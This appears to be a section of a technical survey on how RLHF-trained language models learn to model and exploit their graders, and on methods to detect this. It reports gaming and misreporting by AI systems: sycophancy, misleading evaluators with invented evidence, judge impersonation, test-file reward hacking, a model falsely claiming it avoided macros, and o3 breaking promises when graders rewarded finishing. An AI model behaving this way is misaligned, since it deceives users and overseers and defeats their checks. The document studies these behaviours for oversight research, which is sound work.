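Much of the best-known behavioral evidence comes from old models. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five leading AI assistants and found that all five were sycophantic across varied writing tasks, as summarized in Parris (2026), *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI*. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user questioned the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. Human preference data favored answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

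Shapira and colleagues used both kinds of prompt again in 2026. A model trained with RLHF agreed with users' wrong suggestions more often than the corresponding model without it. The reward models they tested favored agreement slightly more often when the user questioned the first answer. None of this requires a policy to represent the judging process, because the user's opinion is in the prompt.

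A model that agrees too often is easy to catch if someone knows the right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a harder problem, in which training makes wrong answers more difficult for people to recognize. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

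For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they first watched evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

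After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
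| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to follow. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

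Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler possibility is that it learned to write code that works only on simple inputs, because training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. Such code would fool the evaluators even if the model didn't represent them.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since challenged the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. When the researchers reran the experiment, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

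They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories for both networks and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward also rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention this choice. Chandna and colleagues had enough computing power to rerun only one of the three set-ups, and they did not repeat the human study. A milder flaw is that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

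The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about tasks where neither the policy nor the reward model can determine what is true. On such tasks, the policy can't earn reward by being right, so most of what it can still learn is how to persuade.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, but with feedback from users instead of hired annotators. Users differ in ways that a policy can exploit. Suppose 80 percent of users give honest advice a thumbs-up, while flattering but bad advice gets one from the 10 percent who are easily swayed and from nobody else. A policy that can identify the easily swayed users and flatters only them gets 82 percent approval, compared with 80 percent for a policy that is always honest. Training would favor the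 policy that flatters selectively, and the two-point rise in approval would look like a small improvement.

In 2024 Williams and colleagues reported policies that singled out users who could be swayed. Emmons and colleagues cite the work as experimental evidence that optimizing for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. To treat users differently, a policy has to use some information about the individual user, even if only a few telltale phrases, so a uniform habit of flattery can't explain this behavior.

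Later experiments have mostly replaced human evaluators with language models. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies trained on school mathematics problems easily exploited language models prompted to act as judges. The policies did this with ordinary wrong solutions, which is more consistent with a habit than with a plan to exploit the judges.

Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. About 90 percent of its solutions contained these comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The comments suggest that the policy represented the judging process, but it had already been told in its prompt that a judge would have to be convinced. Training could have reinforced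 phrases about judges in the same way as any other text that scored well.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The models are rewarded for winning, so persuading the judge is their explicit goal. The researchers hoped that each debater would expose the other's errors, so that the judge could reach a correct verdict on a question that would otherwise be too hard.

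Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, built a system that contains all three kinds of human model. Two copies of a small language model debated questions about stories that the judge couldn't read, except in passages the debaters quoted. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts about earlier debates, so it was a learned model of human judges. The explicit choice model was a Bradley–Terry formula in the loss function, which converted the judge's confidence into a preference between two possible speeches:

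$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(7\,r(y_0)-7\,r(y_1)\big)$$

Here *r* is the confidence the judge is expected to have in the debater's side after each speech. If one speech leads to a confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.6, training aims for a 67 percent preference for the first. The number 7 takes the place of a rationality parameter, but the researchers chose it because it worked well in training rather than fitting it to human choices. Any emergent judge modeling would be in the debaters, which learned what makes this judge confident.

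Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31 to 67 percent. It also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy. For comparison, the researchers trained "consultants", which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. These also became more persuasive, but their judge became no more accurate.

Debaters and consultants also learned different things about the judge. After training, debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story. Consultants appeared to quote less, though that trend was barely significant, and they repeated themselves more. When another language model, GPT-4o, acted as the judge, the debaters' success had a correlation of 0.98 with their success under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the judge they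 trained with.

Rebuttals contributed less than the theory suggests. Judges were just as accurate after a single round of speeches, in which neither side could respond to the other, as after two rounds. They were right 75 percent of the time when shown two independent consultants side by side, compared with 77 percent for debate and 68 percent for a single consultant. Most of debate's benefit seems to have come from hearing both sides.

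Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics problems with stronger models. One copy of the policy solved the problem, another criticized the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the final answer was right. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable during training, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, the verdicts stayed about as reliable, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed there. Training with an answer checker reached 77.3 percent. Stable accuracy after the peak is useful because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

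The critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded only for defeating the solver, and by late in training they rarely conceded. Against a weakened judge, they invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In early trials without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless something like a word limit restrains them. They describe a concurrent experiment in which solvers became more accurate while critics misled the judge with spurious objections.

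Other results suggest when debate helps. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, selecting the answers that best persuaded a judge lowered answer accuracy on 10 programming problems, and adding a critic removed this effect. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic improved a weak judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and tasks, by 7 to 16 points on a measure of accuracy, and gave no benefit in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them.

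People may not benefit in the same way. Early experiments with human debaters and judges found no significant improvement from debate, though later ones with skilled human debaters did. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, see AI debate as a promising way to oversee systems on contested topics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference in its title from debates where the instructions made winning the main objective and forbade conceding. If that difference is general, tests with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate can help people, and debaters trained on such judges would learn to persuade an audience that responds to arguments differently from the people it stands in for.

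## How can a policy's model of its judges be detected?

A policy that aims to please its grader and a policy that does what its developers want behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Suppose the company in the medicine example replaces the reward model with a fact-checking program, and the retrained policy gives the correct answer, A. The policy might have learned to tell users the truth, or to write whatever it expects a fact-checker to approve. Either policy would pass every test scored by that program, and more training with the program can't favor one over the other, because neither loses any reward.

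An auditor could start by reading what the policy writes. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and some mention their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had not finished training. A user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model decided to satisfy the grader instead of the user.

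Some cases don't show up in written reasoning, though. On evaluations designed to provoke this behavior, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the policy took such actions without writing about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post by the same researchers, points out that a model might also reason about its overseers and then disregard what they reward.

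One can test for reward-seeking by telling the policy in its prompt what a grader prefers and checking whether it follows that preference over the users', but this is not reliable because a capable model may recognize the test. In one transcript, a model passed by choosing the users' preference, but it did so because it expected graders to reward that choice.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

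Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what the policy believed instead of what it read in its prompt. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which a model is trained further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false statement as true. For each statement, they described a world in which it is true, and a language model broke the description into facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents. The documents covered only what a grader or some other party prefers. They never showed an AI system acting on that preference, because the policy might then imitate that behavior.

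Teaching a policy a single new belief about its grader turned out not to be enough to show whether it was serving the grader. Suppose a policy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be serving the grader, or it may have concluded that users probably like them too. This problem appeared in early trials. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European Union law favored comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and switched to comprehensions.

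The final method gives the policy two beliefs that conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the opposite. The measure is the difference in behavior between them:

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here *R* is the share of outputs with feature *f* (in this case, comprehensions), *G* is the grader and *D* is the other party. The subscripts show whether each prefers *f* or its opposite. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points toward the grader's preference. A policy that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap.

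The gap measures the grader's influence relative to the other party's. Suppose that learning the grader's preference shifts the log-odds that the policy writes a comprehension by *g*, and learning the users' preference shifts them by *u*. The log-odds are then *c* + *g* − *u* in the first copy and *c* − *g* + *u* in the second, where *c* is the starting point, so the gap is 2(*g* − *u*). It is zero if the policy ignores both parties, but also if it heeds both equally. Højmark and colleagues therefore compared the grader with three parties: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation on coding style. A model has little reason to care about the regulation, so the gap against it comes closest to measuring the grader's influence alone.

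The three coding choices measured have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. If a policy changes its quotation marks to suit a grader, the change is harmless but shows whose preferences the policy follows.

### Models with known loyalties

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to be loyal to users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. For each version, they instructed the model to act for one party in tasks where the parties disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did. They then deleted the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal, and trained it on the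 edited runs.

On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For example, the grader-loyal version favored the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-loyal version leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the training for loyalty to users had worked least well. That training had still shifted the gap toward users. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in loyalty than at establishing whom a model favors overall.

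A second check used models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research had rewarded two models for code that passed automatic tests, and both learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking) by editing the test files instead of solving the problems. The average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward hacking more strongly.

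The synthetic documents didn't mention editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would not be expected to change its coding style when the grader's preferences changed, so the larger gaps suggest that both models had also learned something more general about satisfying graders.

### OpenAI's o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one o3 training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over each other party grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations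 and uneven on the other two.

Højmark and colleagues separately examined several explanations for the growth, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found that none could adequately account for it. The flat results for the other parties alone don't rule out better absorption, because it magnifies an existing preference but leaves a near-zero gap unchanged.

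They also tested a moral choice, using an evaluation in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
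|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second evaluation, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

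The grader in these documents is a program that scores code, so the results are evidence that training can produce a model of judges in general, but not that o3 modeled human raters. The same method could test for that. For the medicine policy, an auditor could write one set of documents in which the reward model favors confident agreement and users want accuracy, and a second set with the preferences swapped. The auditor could then compare how often the two copies give the wrong answer, B.

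The evidence of growth comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the researchers adjusted their recipe many times before it worked, and in some complex tasks the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them. More capable models might also notice that someone had implanted a belief. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another reason, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

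### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also look for a model of the judges inside the network, for example with a probe, as in the work on reward models. Anthropic builds some of its probes from the difference in a model's activity between two nearly identical sentences, such as one about an assistant writing code and one about an assistant writing code that a grader will score. The probe's reading is higher when the model's activity on a new transcript matches this difference more closely.

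A probe finds only the concept that its designers thought of. A natural language autoencoder produces a description without being asked about anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activity *h* at one point in a text and writes a short description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to reproduce the activity. Training reduces the average error:

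$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\mathrm{reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2\big],\qquad z\sim \mathrm{verbalizer}(h)$$

A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activity. The finished versions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance, so their squared error was 20 to 40 percent of the error from always guessing the average activity.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another model. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

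In one case, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but descriptions of its internal activity presented the line as a way to mislead one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether such a description captures something that affects behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a task like the one in which o3 had ignored a user. The user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the model's activity at the end of the note and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activity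 at that point. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model interpreted the note. The behavior itself depended on details of the prompt and didn't appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

### Errors in the descriptions

The verbalizer often invents details. When given a model's activity on a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than its claims about specifics, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, since nobody can look up what a model was thinking, so these patterns may not hold for claims about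 graders.

Instead, the researchers varied conditions that should affect what a model thinks. They studied evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, which is closely related to grader awareness. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in real use, and more often when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested. They generally mentioned tests less often when the prompts were more realistic. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed signs of awareness, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it suspected a test.

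The researchers took 50 points from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model believes it is being tested. If only one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, this rule would still flag about 5 percent of transcripts. The rule can also miss real cases. On an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 points usually fell outside the passage where the model wrote about being tested.

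The verbalizer is a capable language model, so its descriptions may include inferences that the network under study never made. Anthropic cautions that a description shows at most that a model associates its situation with a concept, and that the model may not be reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic now looks for grader awareness during training and reports on it in system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's testing. Højmark and colleagues report that for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. In those episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

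Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, reports a more detailed study. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training and examined the most worrying ones with a natural language autoencoder. In one transcript, the model was working on code whose stored history contained the reference solution. In its written reasoning, the model justified copying a detail from that solution as sensible engineering, but the autoencoder's descriptions of its internal activity referred to needing the reasoning to look like good practice and not like matching the grader. A probe for boredom had flagged the transcript, evidently by chance.

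To measure how common grader awareness was, Anthropic sampled 50 random points from each of a set of coding transcripts and had a Claude model judge the descriptions in context. Most of the awareness was "nominal", meaning that the policy only registered that a grader existed. Some was "exploitative", meaning that the policy considered how the grader would interpret its actions. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in tasks that Anthropic had classified as vulnerable, where the policy might be able to exploit the model that scored its work. In these tasks, both kinds became more common during training, but nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the policy's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

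Probes supported these findings. Their readings were higher in the vulnerable tasks, but that could reflect any difference between the two sets of tasks. Stronger evidence is that, within the vulnerable tasks, readings were higher for transcripts the autoencoder had flagged. Sparse autoencoders did not detect grader awareness.

Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected behavior by weakening it slightly while the model worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or say that it was following instructions. It also earned less reward for its behavior, and reward fell most when Anthropic weakened the most specific idea, a style that exploits an AI judge. Some of the model's awareness of its graders therefore affected how it presented its work, although Anthropic saw little change in the solutions themselves.

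Grader awareness was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for coding, so these habits might be weaker outside training. But when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look like real use, the habits became less common while grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the prompts must therefore contribute to the habits. Anthropic ran the whole study on a different version of the model from the one it released, and it doesn't consider the findings a cause for concern about the model's alignment.

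Anthropic reported on evaluation awareness in its behavioral tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is sound, because a judge's opinion that a thought influenced a choice is weaker evidence than changing the thought and observing the choice.

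*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured one such effect in a quick outside experiment. It gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of attempts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. Fable 5.2 may have wanted to look good, or it may have taken the line as a hint that its developers would object to cheating. Contrastive finetuning can separate these explanations because it makes the two parties' wishes conflict.

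### A hidden objective to find

All these methods are easier to judge when somebody knows the right answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a game for this purpose. They trained a small Claude model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all RLHF reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide its reasons for doing so. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, so it was using its beliefs about reward models rather than only repeating the behaviors it had been trained to perform.

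Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

Later researchers gave the investigation to AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that agents using a sparse autoencoder could succeed only if the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the Oxford study. This limits the autoencoder's usefulness, because an auditor who already has those documents could search them directly. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own version, agents that could search only the part of the training data containing the documents often found them almost immediately.

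Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the objective without any training data. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in an unlikely place and used the autoencoder to describe the model's activity as it answered. The descriptions identified the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. To win, an agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting such biases, not just list its odd habits. The autoencoder helped agents explain the habits but didn't help them find significantly more.

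The verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so what it said about the Oxford study may have come from its own weights. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether a model has certain beliefs about its judges, but it does matter to one who wants to know whether those beliefs were active when the model wrote a particular recipe. The result also depended on where in the network the researchers read the activity. Two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

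### Presence and effect

To establish that a policy models its judges, an auditor has to show that the policy contains information about them. Showing that this information affects behavior requires changing the information or the policy's beliefs and observing what the policy does. Good behavior under the usual grader doesn't establish that the information is present or that it affects behavior.

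| Method | What a positive result establishes | Why a negative result may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the policy's written reasoning | Presence | The policy can act on a belief without writing it down |
| Probes and natural language autoencoders | Presence, if other evidence agrees | The tool may look at the wrong layer or the wrong part of the text |
| Changing the internal activity | An effect on behavior | The change may be too weak or miss part of the representation |
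| Contrastive finetuning | An effect of beliefs about the grader | The policy may not have absorbed or recalled the new beliefs |

An effect on behavior doesn't reveal where in the network information about the judge is represented. The o3 experiments show that a model's beliefs about a grader can determine whether it keeps a promise, but they don't identify a pattern of activity that an auditor could monitor. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 identified such a pattern, and changing it altered how the model presented its work. A company worried about its medicine policy would need both kinds of evidence. Contrastive finetuning could show whether answer A depends on the fact-checker, and a probe that had passed a causal test could then detect when the model uses the same representation.

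## What remains after the choice model or the reward model is taken out?

Several training methods leave out a part of RLHF that carries information about people. Some have no separate reward model, some drop the Bradley–Terry formula, and some replace human raters with a program or another AI model. In most of these methods, something else does at least some of what the missing part did.

### The DPO derivation

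Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual RLHF objective with its KL penalty. For a single prompt *x* and a starting policy π_ref, the objective equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

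where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Only the last KL term depends on the policy π. It is never negative and reaches zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. The normalizing term *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to one, but it is a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical to compute.

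DPO avoids that computation by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β ln *Z*(*x*) appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

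Training puts the current policy in place of π\* and adjusts its weights to make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become about 7.4 times as likely as the starting policy to give one answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to give another. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 2 and −1. The score gap is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so the policy predicts that 57 percent of raters prefer the first answer. If a rater does choose it, the next update is weighted in proportion to 0.43, the probability the policy gave to the opposite choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

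In the medicine example, raters vote 60–40 for the wrong answer, B, over the correct one, A. To match that vote when β is 0.1, B's log-ratio must be 4.05 higher than A's. A policy that started evenly split then gives B 98 percent of the time, as it would under RLHF, even though its log-ratios still imply that only 60 percent of raters prefer B.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a standard RLHF model. DPO can therefore match RLHF without a separate reward model, but it still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy itself predicting people's verdicts.

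### Auditing a policy that is its own reward model

An auditor who has the weights of both the trained and the starting policy can still find out how a DPO policy rates an answer. The rating is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two policies give that answer, and it can be put through the same benchmarks and rewriting tests as a reward model's scores. However, Raheja and Pochhi point out that these ratings are poorly calibrated for answers the starting policy almost never gives. Such answers would make up most of a search through every one-word reply, a method that exposed odd preferences in reward models.

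Correcting a bias is also harder. In RLHF, developers who find that a reward model penalizes hedging can edit its last layer before they train the policy. A DPO policy has no layer that produces only a score, so any edit to its ratings also changes what it writes. When an auditor can first measure a bias in the policy's ratings, the bias already affects what the policy writes. Developers can look for biases in the comparisons before training, but the comparisons don't show what the network will learn from them.

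DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that such methods need data covering everything the policy might write, while methods that generate new answers during training need data covering only what the best policy would write. When DPO training makes an answer outside the fixed set more likely, no rater or reward model scores that answer.

Developers also lose a reward model they could use for other purposes. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, notes that a separate reward model can serve several tasks, whereas methods without one are typically specific to a task. A separate model can also pick the best of several answers when a user asks a question. The DPO log-ratio could do this too, but computing it requires running two full language models on every answer.

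A variant called SimPO removes the starting policy from the formula as well. As Raheja and Pochhi describe it, SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. An auditor then needs only one model to compute the score, but can no longer tell how much of it comes from training on raters' preferences and how much from the probabilities the policy started with.

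### Weaker assumptions about scores

Other methods change the formula instead of the network. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Let *z* be the score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, computed from log-ratios as in DPO. IPO minimizes (*z* − 1)². In the medicine example, if *d* is B's lead over A, IPO minimizes 0.6(*d* − 1)² + 0.4(−*d* − 1)². The minimum is at *d* = 0.2, the share of raters who prefer B minus the share who prefer A.

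This straight line helps when raters are unanimous. Bradley–Terry can match a unanimous vote only with an infinite gap, so DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers. IPO stops at a gap of 1. For the 60–40 vote, with β at 0.1 and an even start, IPO raises B's share to 88 percent, compared with 98 percent under Bradley–Terry. IPO no longer assumes the Bradley–Terry account of human error, but it still gives each answer a single score and favors B.

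*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model needs only to put answers in the right order, a property it calls order consistency. If developers use the model to pick the best of several answers, any transformation of its scores that preserves the order leads to the same pick. The Bradley–Terry loss is meant to produce order consistency, but so is a simpler method that trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without showing it the other answer. The classifier's log-odds of a win serve as the score. Across more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and two datasets, the paper found that these classifiers were an effective alternative.

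In the medicine example, B wins 60 percent of its comparisons and A wins 40 percent, so the classifier gives them scores of 0.41 and −0.41. The order is the same as under Bradley–Terry, but the gap is twice as large. The larger gap makes no difference when picking the best of several answers. But in RLHF with β at 0.1, it would multiply the odds of B by about 3,300 instead of 58. Order consistency alone therefore does not determine what a KL-penalized policy will do.

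Two assumptions about people remain: each answer has a true value, and raters pick the better answer at least half the time, with fewer errors as the difference in value grows. The medicine vote violates the second assumption if raters want correct information.

Sun and colleagues also suggest having raters compare answers to different prompts. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often close in quality, and in one of their worked examples, raters identify the better one only about 67 percent of the time. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so under their assumptions raters make fewer errors. But this assumes that people can judge, for example, an answer about medicine and a poem on a common scale, which is a stronger assumption than comparing answers to the same prompt requires.

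### Nash learning

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most theoretical work on learning from comparisons uses a fixed curve to turn score gaps into choices, which rules out cyclic preferences. But a group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

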